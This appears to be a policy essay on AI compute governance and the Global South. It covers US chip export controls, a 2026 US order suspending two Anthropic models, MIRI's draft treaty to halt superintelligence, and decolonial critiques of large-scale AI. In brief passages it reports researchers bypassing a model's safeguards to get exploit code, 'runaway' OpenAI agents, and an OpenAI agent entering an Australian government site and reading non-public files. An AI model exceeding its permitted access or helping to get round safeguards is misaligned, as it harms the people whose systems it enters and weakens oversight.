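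China, the main target of the controls, then got better terms. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of 20,800 (1,300 trillion operations a second times 16 bits).

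The conditions protect American buyers. Exporters must prove they have met domestic demand and delayed no US orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. For any product, shipments to China may not exceed half of shipments to the United States. If American customers bought 400,000 H200s, Chinese customers could buy up to 200,000, four times the quota the Framework had set for India.

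The bureau defended this loosening with the same phrase it had used for the restrictions, the security benefits of American leadership in AI. A justification that supports both denying chips and selling them is a weak test of risk. A decent defence of the new policy is that China still can't easily buy chips above the limit and that selling older ones keeps customers away from Huawei. But that argument is about markets, which supports the critics' point that commercial interests can change a security rule.

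### "Enforced technological underdevelopment"

*The LLM Mirage*, by Gupta and Reddie (2026) of the University of California, Berkeley, focuses on this instability, though most of its argument concerns American strategy. They think US policy treats the compute behind a model as a measure of how dangerous it is, and they call this belief a mirage. They report that Ukraine's army runs small models with millions of parameters on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A Chinese dataset trains an object detector to find radar and missile parts on American destroyers, which also takes little compute. Chinese firms have trained leading language models on chips that complied with the controls.

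Gupta and Reddie argue that officials never defined weaponised AI, so they had no fixed standard of evidence to meet before loosening the rules. The debate could then shift from preventing harm to negotiating over infrastructure and sales. Their main example is the H200 decision.

Gupta and Reddie argue in two short subsections that export controls and thresholds hold poorer countries back. They write that the tiers sorted countries by their place in supply chains and alliances, with no evidence about what each country might do with a chip. They also call compute controls an instance of securitization, which means presenting an issue as an existential threat to justify exceptional measures. On their account, it is mostly institutions in the North that present the issue this way, and for the South the resulting safety "manifests as enforced technological underdevelopment". They say thresholds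 become a barrier to entry for local innovators, who then have to depend on software and infrastructure from the North.

The claim about sorting follows from the text of the Framework. Gupta and Reddie give almost no evidence for the claim about underdevelopment. They cite one paper, which is about whose knowledge counts in AI ethics. They don't say how many chips were refused, name a laboratory that lost an order, or compare countries before and after a rule. The Framework is the policy that best fits their description, but it was no longer in force when they published.

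The claim that thresholds keep companies in poorer countries out of AI holds for some thresholds but not others. A limit on chip performance determines which chips need an export licence, so it can affect a buyer in Lagos if the rule covers Nigeria. Biden's training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations only required companies to report training runs above it. A start-up with 1,700 H100s, a full year's purchases under the small-order exemption, would need more than four and a half years of continuous training to reach that threshold. It's hard to see how the reporting requirement could keep such a company out of the business.

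Gupta and Reddie's other claims about fairness are more plausible. Large firms can absorb the cost of reporting and secure facilities more easily than small ones can, although the paper doesn't estimate the difference. Gupta and Reddie also point out that people in African, Southeast Asian and Latin American countries face immediate risks from imported surveillance systems, most of which don't need a frontier model. That is a reason to control other exports too, but it doesn't show that chip controls harm the people under surveillance.

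Gupta and Reddie's remedy could even make things worse for the South. They want officials to test what combinations of data, algorithms and hardware can do, and to set controls by the results. If a test found that someone could automate the discovery of software flaws on mid-range chips, the kind poorer countries are most likely to own, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds at once. Two American institutions, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National AI Research Resource, would run the tests. Gupta and Reddie admit that centralised testing favours those with access to it, and they want independent researchers and civil society to help govern it. But Ghana's government, for example, would have no more say over the rules than it does now.

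### The order of June 2026

The clearest case of dependence on a revocable American service involves AI models rather than chips. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

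Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), required the company to get an individual licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, and organisations incorporated outside it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes this licence requirement as an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, and without a licence it had that effect.

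Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Its other models kept running.

The controls lasted 18 days, from 12 June to 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows. Press accounts differ on the length. Bove (2026), in Fortune, gives two weeks, DW about three, and S&P Global (2026) roughly two and a half, followed by a partial reversal. That partial reversal came before the controls ended. On 26 June Lutnick freed Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic says the organisations that regained access then were American.

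On the public record, it is doubtful that Fable 5 was dangerous enough to justify any of this. The government acted after Amazon researchers got around the safeguards and had the model identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says it then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restriction. Four members of Congress asked the department in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) whether the capability was unique to these models and what evidence it had. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that no review by other departments was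 necessary.

The letter's legal basis is doubtful too. It relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also questions whether answering a prompt exports a technology, since the user never sees the model's weights or code.

Commentators in the South took the episode as a warning. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026), a Pakistani magazine article, compares American AI policy with the nuclear programme that President Eisenhower offered the world in 1953. It argues that Washington decided who could learn through that programme and who would lose access, and that Pakistan learned from later sanctions that shared expertise could be withdrawn. By this reasoning, the June order shows that a Pakistani university,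 an Indian hospital or a Nigerian financial company that builds on an American model could also lose access.

The article exaggerates when it describes the two models as already part of classrooms, laboratories and companies around the world. The public had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. A hospital with an established product would almost certainly have been using an older model, which stayed available. The order also had no tiers and treated British and Nigerian banks the same, so the division it made was between Americans and everyone else, not between North and South.

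But Ahmad is right that access could be revoked. One letter, without a public rule or hearing, ended a service worldwide on a Friday evening. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own chips would not have been affected. This is the best explanation so far of why owning chips brings more independence than renting them, even when the seller is American in both cases. It also explains why a country might want chips even if it can't use them as efficiently as Amazon can.

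### What governments ask for instead

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the resulting New Delhi Declaration set the goal of democratising compute, or spreading access to it more widely. Very different policies could fit that goal. Cheap credits on an American cloud would spread access but leave countries dependent on American providers, whereas a public data centre in each region would reduce that dependence at far greater cost. According to Ahmad, the White House's technology chief, Michael Kratsios, used the same summit to reject multilateral governance of AI in favour of agreements with one country at a time. That approach leaves the US government free to decide how much access each country gets.

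Supporters of compute governance propose using it to redistribute AI development, which Sastry and colleagues list among its uses. A state that can block chip sales to China can also direct some chips to countries such as Ghana. The Framework would have provided some of what this requires, because the bureau planned to publish a tally of the computing power licensed to each country. But the Framework set only an upper limit. Redistribution would need a guaranteed minimum and someone to pay for the chips when a country can't, and no version of the American rules has included either.

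China's government makes the most direct appeal to the critics. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping announced the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which by Ahmad's count has 29 founding members. Xi called it an answer "to the call of the Global South" and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. That averages 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world, and it provides training rather than hardware. His premier, Li Qiang, has also spoken of sharing computing power, but China has somewhere between 10% and 16% of the world's compute and its own companies want more, so it may not have many chips to give away.

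## The case that a halt treaty would preserve the present order

The United States sets its chip rules alone and can change them with a letter. A halt treaty would bind every state that joined it, including the United States, and the best-known draft sets the same training limit for all of them. A uniform limit removes the complaint about tiers and quotas, but critics could still object to the timing. If states stopped AI development now, two of them would hold most of the chips and nearly all of the best models, and the treaty might preserve that advantage.

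The founding critics of AI colonialism did not argue that a halt treaty would preserve the present order. Pakistan's and China's ambassadors have come close at the UN Security Council, where both objected to security measures that shut other countries out of technology. The full case has to draw on their statements, Png's questions about who writes the rules, and an argument India made in 1998 against the nuclear non-proliferation system.

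### The draft treaty's terms

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California argue that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone on Earth. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which shows what a ban on superintelligence might look like. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its drafters say they aren't policymakers and that their numbers are guesses.

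Every member state would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order and, by Epoch AI's estimate, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A lower limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training that developers give a model after its main run, and to any new work on models that existed before the treaty. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state would have to submit the training code to a new International Superintelligence Agency. The run could go ahead if the agency didn't answer within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked.

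These limits are low enough to affect small developers. A start-up with 1,700 H100s would reach the treaty's cap in about 17 days, but would need years to reach Biden's threshold. The agency's executive council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example to allow medical technology or self-driving cars.

The rules on chips would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the cap, so the drafters exempt smaller clusters. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to move the clusters covered by the rules into declared facilities and give the agency a register of their locations and serial numbers. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, for instance by using cameras and power readings or by rerunning a declared job to see whether it gave the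 same result. If they couldn't tell whether a cluster was training a forbidden model, its owner would have to switch it off.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let someone build the same system with fewer chips. The restricted subjects include more efficient training methods, training on consumer hardware or on many scattered computers, approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and better AI chips. The agency would decide which work to ban and which to monitor. Nobody in a member state could fund, publish or teach banned research, and the agency could track the locations and employers of researchers in these fields.

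Each member would have one vote in a conference, which would elect ten of the executive council's fifteen members. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The council would approve surprise inspections and changes to the limits.

A state that refused to join would find it very hard to buy AI chips, because the draft sets a presumption against selling them to non-members. A member could also take "Protective Actions" against any state, member or not, if there were credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence in violation of the treaty's limits. Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council would normally come first, but after that the member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. The draft rules out annexation, regime change and taking resources, but the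 executive council would review an attack only once it had begun.

MIRI's technical governance team has since written a fuller proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would also limit training and dangerous research while leaving people free to use today's safe AI applications. It relies heavily on verification because the parties wouldn't trust each other. The United States and China would lead the coalition, so the privileged group would be smaller than the draft treaty's five states. The team accepts that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

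### What the leading states would keep

The draft treaty would leave existing chips with the countries that have them. Each state would gather its clusters into facilities on its own territory, so the agency's first register would closely match today's distribution, with most of the computing power in the United States. Members could buy more chips from each other, with a presumption of approval. But the agency would judge each sale of chipmaking machines by the risk that the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. Taiwan already has chip factories, while a country that wanted its first one would need the agency to trust that it would do neither.

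Companies would also keep their existing models, because the cap applies to training and the draft does not require them to delete models that exceeded it before the treaty began. OpenAI could keep selling access to its best model and could improve it in runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. A new laboratory in Nairobi would have to build its own model with no more than 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft, member states would gain no access to models they did not train unless the owner agreed. A Kenyan hospital that wanted the best model would therefore have to rent it, and the draft includes no protection against a sudden cutoff like the American order of June 2026.

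The research ban might be the worst part of the draft treaty for a country with few chips. Such a country's best hope of competing is to get more out of the hardware it has, and the draft restricts the research that would make this possible. There is a good reason for the ban, because a method that lets a poor university train a powerful model also lets everyone else do it. But an American company with a very capable model could tolerate the ban much more easily than a Kenyan company with a weak one.

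Open-weight models reduce this advantage. Anyone who downloaded one before the treaty would still have it afterwards, and could run it on fewer than 16 H100s without registration. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Clément Delangue of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's runaway agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. So a halt would preserve a monopoly over closed models, but other countries would still have some capable open ones.

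The claim that everyone else would have to accept inspection is the weakest part of the charge. American and Chinese companies would have to accept it too, and inspectors would spend most of their time on them because they have the large clusters. Some governments in poor countries might have nothing to register. The treaty does leave some room for unequal treatment, since the agency may adjust its checks to a site's importance for national security, and a military power can invoke national security more easily than Ghana can. Still, sending inspectors into Microsoft's data centres counts against the claim that the treaty would protect Microsoft.

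The rule on attacks is much less equal in practice. Any member may use force, but few have the means to destroy a data centre on another continent, and none could safely bomb one in the United States or China. The attacking state also decides for itself whether the evidence is credible, and many governments remember that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. This article of the draft illustrates the TWAIL scholars' argument that identically worded rules can affect states unequally.

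President Trump rejects a halt, although one might expect Washington to want one if it protected the American lead so well. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States was leading "over China by a lot, and everyone else" and would keep it that way, as Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reported. He evidently thinks the United States will stay ahead by continuing to develop AI. His opposition is decent evidence against the suspicion that the leading state designed the halt for its own benefit. It doesn't settle what effect a halt would have, because a government can reject a deal that would have helped it, and because whether poorer countries would catch up faster without a limit is a separate question.

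### How close the nuclear comparison is

The drafters themselves cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 as a precedent. It openly divides its 191 members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

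In return they received two promises. Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members to help others develop it where they can, with particular attention to developing countries.

| | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may have the dangerous thing | Five named states may keep nuclear weapons | No state may build superintelligence or train above the cap, but owners keep existing models |
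| Inspections | Compulsory for states without weapons, voluntary for the five | Compulsory for all members |
| Promise by the states that are ahead | To negotiate towards disarmament | No duty to delete or share models |
| Peaceful use | A right, with a duty to help others | Easier chip sales between members, and voluntary contributions to help states use safe AI |
| Leaving | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, and the state must give up or disable its registered chips |
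| Use of force | No clause | Allowed as a last resort, including against non-members |

The AI draft's central prohibition is fairer than that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it stops the United States, China and India alike from building larger models. A copy of the nuclear treaty would allow the first two to continue while forbidding India to start. The draft's exceptions cover particular uses of AI, so no state gets a permanent licence because of what it did before a certain date.

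The draft gives poorer states less in return than Article IV does, however. A government that signs gets an assurance that nobody else will build superintelligence, which advocates say is reason enough to sign because poorer countries would not survive it either. But the draft gives that government no right to the useful technology that is still permitted. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, and members may fund programmes that help others use safe systems, but they don't have to.

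Treaty rights may mean little in practice. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, several exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales of nuclear equipment. Governments in the South have long complained that such restrictions take away the rights that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave them. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had still not signed the treaty. The United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted India as a partner. The H200 decision shows that Washington can make similar exceptions to its chip rules.

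The Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament promise has a mixed record too. The Federation of American Scientists counts roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads in the world, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but all five recognised nuclear states still have them. When the treaty's members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the states without weapons gave up the chance to withhold renewal until the five disarmed. The AI draft has no end date either, and any one member can block an amendment. A fixed term of perhaps ten years would give poorer states something to bargain with, but it would also give a company waiting to resume its work a date to plan for.

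The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for avoiding two classes of country. It forbids chemical weapons to all of its 193 members and required those with stockpiles to destroy them. The United States was the last declared possessor to finish, in 2023. An AI treaty on the same principle would make companies delete all models above the cap, or at least stop running them. This would answer most of the charge that a treaty locks in the present leaders. But Washington and Beijing would be much harder to persuade, and people in poorer countries would lose tools they now use.

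### India's charge of "nuclear apartheid"

India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Later that year Jaswant Singh, who advised the prime minister and soon became foreign minister, defended the tests in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argued that the treaty had legitimized a few countries' nuclear weapons while treating everyone else's as a danger. Western governments said that nuclear deterrence kept them safe, and Singh asked why it should work for them but not for India. For decades India had called for all countries to disarm, and the nuclear powers had answered by making their privilege permanent in 1995. He concluded that if they would not give up their weapons, India was entitled to the same security.

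Part of this argument applies easily to AI. American officials describe leadership in AI as a source of security and prosperity, much as they described nuclear deterrence. An Indian minister could ask why those benefits are legitimate for the United States but too dangerous for India. That question is a strong objection to export controls and to the Biden administration's tiers, under which the United States would have kept building while limiting what India could buy.

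Singh's argument has less force against a halt, because it depended on the bomb being useful to its owner. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion. If the drafters are right that superintelligence would kill everyone, including its builders, nobody gains security by having it or loses any by going without. Forbidding it to everyone would then be more like forbidding a dangerous virus experiment than like reserving the bomb for five countries.

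That reply only works for someone who accepts the theory. If the drafters are wrong, and models trained with ten or a hundred times the permitted compute would be safe and very useful, the treaty would have stopped the development of an economically important technology while American companies owned the best versions of it. To judge the charge, governments therefore have to decide how likely catastrophe is and how much poorer countries would lose if the fear turned out to be mistaken. The Indian government may reasonably want its own scientists to answer those questions before it accepts the answers of a research institute in California.

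India also had the choice in 1998 to stay outside the nuclear treaty and build its weapons. It suffered sanctions for a few years and eventually got its exemption. The AI draft would take that choice away. A country that stayed outside would be cut off from new chips, and members could attack its data centres if it started a large training run anyway. The drafters defend this by comparing a single superintelligence to a mass nuclear exchange. If the comparison is right, no country can be allowed to opt out, but signing would hardly be voluntary for a state that doubts it.

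Pakistan, which never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, now applies the treaty's language of peaceful use to AI. In November 2026 its ambassador, Syed Haider Shah, told the Security Council that measures taken in the name of technological security must not become tools for blocking other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, and that all states, especially developing ones, keep their right to use technology peacefully, according to the Turkish news report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. Shah was not discussing a halt treaty, and he accepted the need for safeguards. But his statement suggests that Pakistan would want such a treaty to include something like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Article IV, which protects the right to peaceful use.

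### Amodei's proposal, and China's position

Some people in the AI industry want to slow AI development without stopping it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Arab News' *Why has the AI race reached the UN Security Council?*, he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The Indian news agency ANI summarised his plan in three steps: companies would admit outside evaluators, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally.

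A critic would worry more about this plan than about the draft treaty, because the leading companies would agree on the pace among themselves, without a vote by any conference of states, and would keep their lead while slowing down. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since Arab News reported that it was expected to go public in November at a value of around $2 trillion. But slowing down would also cost Anthropic money, and a company that only wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to begin by inviting outsiders to inspect its work.

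Amodei's earlier writing gives more grounds for the suspicion. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies seek a clear advantage in AI, partly by blocking or delaying its rivals' access to chips. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries in return for their support. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's nuclear programme, which Ahmad cites as a warning.

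Pacing AI development fits easily with keeping democracies ahead. A coalition with a large lead can give up some of it to work on safety, and export controls keep the lead large enough to do so. This sequence makes sense to someone who fears that the Chinese government would misuse powerful AI. Seen from Islamabad, the leading countries are restricting everyone else's hardware first and then recommending restraint. Unlike the draft treaty, which would merely fail to change who is ahead, this plan is designed to keep the leader ahead.

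Amodei asked for less than this at the Security Council on 23 September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to evaluate frontier models. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he also proposed common testing standards and international reporting of serious incidents. None of these proposals would stop a poorer country from building anything it could plausibly build.

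China's ambassador, Fu Cong, spoke at the same meeting and criticised American policy in general, not Amodei's essay. He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge in a "quest for digital hegemony", according to the news agency dpa-AFX in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. According to a Chinese report of the speech, 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he called for open-source development, more representation and a stronger voice for developing countries, and the UN as the main channel for governing AI. He also invited more states to join the World AI Cooperation Organisation in Shanghai.

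Two months later Fu used language closer to that used about nuclear technology. He asked the Council to protect every country's legitimate right to the peaceful use of technology and warned against defining national security too broadly, as El Balad's *الصين* reported from Egypt. These are objections to exclusion, and Fu didn't reject limits themselves. In September he had called for better regulation and emergency response. A halt that covered the United States and left chip sales open would meet several of his demands.

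China has its own reasons for speaking this way, since it wants American chips and wants other countries to use Chinese models. In the 1960s Beijing denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the superpowers to keep their monopoly, but in 1992 it joined as one of the five recognised nuclear states. Both of MIRI's designs would again give China a privileged position, with a reserved seat in the draft treaty and joint leadership in the later agreement. If China were offered such a position, it might stop supporting the Global South.

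### Who would decide

The main objection from Png and the Third World Approaches to International Law (TWAIL) scholars is that a treaty can set equal limits and still come from an unequal process. A treaty that made every company delete its best models would still face this objection.

The five reserved seats on the draft's executive council are the easiest part to criticize. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, observes in a commentary that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. Africa and Latin America have no permanent seat, and neither does India, the most populous country. The draft would carry this 1945 arrangement into a new institution for AI.

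The five permanent seats carry less power than those on the Security Council, though, because the draft gives nobody a veto in the executive council. A majority is eight of fifteen votes if everyone attends, and the ten elected members could together outvote the five even on decisions that need two-thirds. The five could still keep their seats forever, because changing the voting rules requires an amendment, which any member can block. The Chemical Weapons Convention's executive council, by contrast, has 41 members and no permanent seats, although the rules for choosing members take the size of a country's chemical industry into account.

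Poorer countries have an even smaller role in most existing arrangements. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body looked at seven international AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declaration from Britain's safety summit at Bletchley Park. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, while 118, well over half of the UN's members, had taken part in none, and these were mainly in the Global South.

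AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a blog post from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The Assembly has also set up a scientific panel on AI, which can publish findings about runaway agents but can't order a company to stop a training run.

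The meeting on 23 September was the Security Council's first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France called it and invited four speakers who all work in North America: Altman, Amodei, Delangue, and Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who co-chairs the UN panel. Altman told the Council that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people should help shape them. That would give American voters some influence over OpenAI, but voters in Malawi would gain none unless their government also had a say.

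Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, made this case most directly. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) reports her saying that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or simply receive standards they had little part in writing. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. She asked for a share in making the rules and did not call for fewer of them. Her country had been in Tier 3 of the Biden administration's Framework.

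Russia, which has a permanent seat on the Security Council, wanted less international authority. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that each state should decide its own controls and that talks between governments should proceed by consensus (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, 2026). Consensus would protect a small country from rules it disliked, but it would also let Russia block any halt. The same week, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, warned against technological exclusion and backed the Chinese initiative (*Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, Geo News, 2026). So the governments that criticise Northern control of AI disagree about how strong a global body should be.

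The United States opposed creating such a body. Michael Kratsios said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that dialogue must not "drift towards global governance". But the United States was negotiating with China at the time. Before Trump and Xi met on 24 September, their governments had discussed notifying each other about AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Axios reported the next day that they had agreed on a channel for these notifications and on a continuing dialogue.

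A channel between Washington and Beijing makes sense as a first step, because no halt can work without the two countries that have most of the compute. But AI systems can also harm countries outside the channel. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and read non-public files. Australia is a rich American ally with a capable intelligence service, but it has no place in the new channel, and neither does the Congo. If the channel grows into a treaty, the two governments will probably settle the limits, inspections and penalties before other countries see a text, and then ask them to sign it.

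## The decolonial case for stopping large-scale AI

Some critics who call AI colonial disagree that poorer countries would be better off with more compute, an assumption behind most objections to chip controls and halt treaties. They argue that the largest models depend on taking data without permission, paying labellers badly and using up minerals, water and power, as in the supply chain that Muldoon and Wu describe. If they are right, distributing chips more fairly would also spread the damage. A Nigerian rival to ChatGPT would still need mined minerals for its chips and labellers to read descriptions of child abuse.

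These critics want countries to give up on general-purpose systems that need thousands of chips and build small AI tools for particular jobs instead.

### Karen Hao's "Empire of AI"

The journalist Karen Hao gives the best-known version of this argument in *Empire of AI*, her book about OpenAI. In a Democracy Now! interview about the book, she said she was criticising Silicon Valley's "scale-at-all-costs approach". OpenAI bet on feeding ever more data to ever larger computers, and other companies followed. Hao accepts that these companies don't use the open violence of the old empires, but she writes that they too seize resources, including artists' work, people's online posts, land, energy and water.

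Hao (2026), in *Data Rich*, draws two more parallels between AI companies and empires. The companies influence which research gets done on the limits of their systems, much as empires controlled information. They also claim a civilising mission, in which a "good empire" has to control AI before a bad actor uses it to destroy humanity. Hao therefore treats the fear of rogue AI as part of how the companies justify their power, so she is unlikely to support a treaty based on that fear.

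She advises every country except the United States and China to stop looking for a place in the large-model race and to ask instead which problems it needs to solve and what kind of AI would help. Her examples include Masakhane, a network of African researchers who work on African languages, and specialised models that balance electricity grids or cut a building's energy use. *The AI Resist List*, a catalogue of protests that she launched with other journalists and researchers in May 2026, makes the same distinction. It compares AI to transport, which ranges from bicycles to rockets, and opposes the AI equivalent of rockets.

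The argument is stronger for some harms than for others. OpenAI could have paid its Kenyan labellers ten times as much and ended up with the same model, so the low pay isn't a result of scale. A larger training run on the same chips, however, uses more electricity whoever owns them. A government that wants its own frontier model could promise decent wages, but it would still need the electricity.

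### Gebru and Torres's alternative

Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), goes further than Hao. She thinks it is a mistake even to try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and Torres trace that ambition to a group of movements, including transhumanism and effective altruism, whose ideas they say descend from twentieth-century eugenics. They conclude that researchers should work on "defined tasks" for which they can develop safety protocols.

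The history is disputed. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether grouping these movements under one label explains anything. But the practical proposal doesn't depend on the history. An engineer can test a tool that looks for tumours in X-rays because she knows what goes in and what should come out, but she can't test a chatbot for every use because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do.

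Gebru (2026), in *Frugal AI*, gives the example of Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes and translates speech. Older speech recognition made mistakes, but she says it didn't invent whole passages as Whisper does. Doctors have used Whisper for patient notes, and in one case it turned a remark about someone wearing a necklace into a sentence about a man killing people with a knife. This is a good reason to keep Whisper out of hospitals, but it doesn't show that small models do better on average, which would require comparing error rates.

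Gebru also criticises a well-scoped system, Meta's No Language Left Behind, which has the single task of translating among 200 languages, 55 of them African. She objects because, after Meta announced it, investors told small African language companies to close. She collaborates with two such organisations, Ghana NLP and Lesan, which works on Ethiopian languages. So she cares about who owns a tool and whether local competitors survive it, as well as whether it is well-scoped. She proposes that small organisations form a federation, share data and offer customers a single interface to all their languages.

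Gebru doesn't reject owning computers either. DAIR is building a small cluster for about $400,000, and she says renting the same capacity from a cloud company would cost almost $2 million a year. The cluster would pay for itself in under three months, not counting electricity and upkeep. The draft halt treaty would exempt 16 H100s from registration, and the cluster costs less than those would, so the treaty would probably let DAIR keep it. The draft's limits on research into more efficient training would be a bigger problem for frugal AI.

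### Indigenous data sovereignty

Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that an Indigenous people should control data about its members, land and culture. It gives the people a right to refuse requests for that data, even when a company offers money or a useful product in return.

Hao and Gebru both use the example of Te Hiku Media, a nonprofit Māori radio broadcaster in New Zealand. Colonial policy nearly wiped out the Māori language, and Te Hiku had decades of recordings of fluent speakers. It wanted learners to be able to search them, but few people had the language skills and time to transcribe them. Te Hiku asked its community whether it wanted an automatic transcription tool, gathered more speech from volunteers and built one. When an American company asked to license the data, Te Hiku refused, saying its work had to serve Māori first. Its leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni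 Mahelona, compare such offers to selling confiscated land back to its owners.

Refusing a licence stops one buyer, but it can't stop a company from scraping recordings that are already public. A compute cap wouldn't stop that either, since a speech model for one language needs little compute.

Some Indigenous knowledge may not survive being turned into data. CCCB Lab's *Countering Digital Colonialism* describes research by the geographer Jason Young on Inuit in the Canadian Arctic. Young argues that skills such as reading sea ice, which young people used to learn on the land with their elders, lose their context when officials turn them into maps and archives.

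Data sovereignty of this kind belongs to a people rather than a state. New Zealand and Canada are rich countries in the Global North, and a national data centre in Auckland would not give Māori control over their recordings unless the government agreed. Similarly, the government of India or Kenya could win control over data held by Google and then ignore the communities the data came from.

### Campaigns against data centres in Chile and Uruguay

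In Cerrillos, on the outskirts of Santiago, residents fought a Google data centre that received a permit in 2020. According to Hao, they said they would not accept it unless Google could show how it would benefit them. They went door to door with leaflets and took the case to an environmental court. In February 2024 the court partly blocked the permit and told Google to revise its application and take climate change into account. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) reports that Google then suspended the project. The government also set up round tables where residents, officials and companies discuss data centres.

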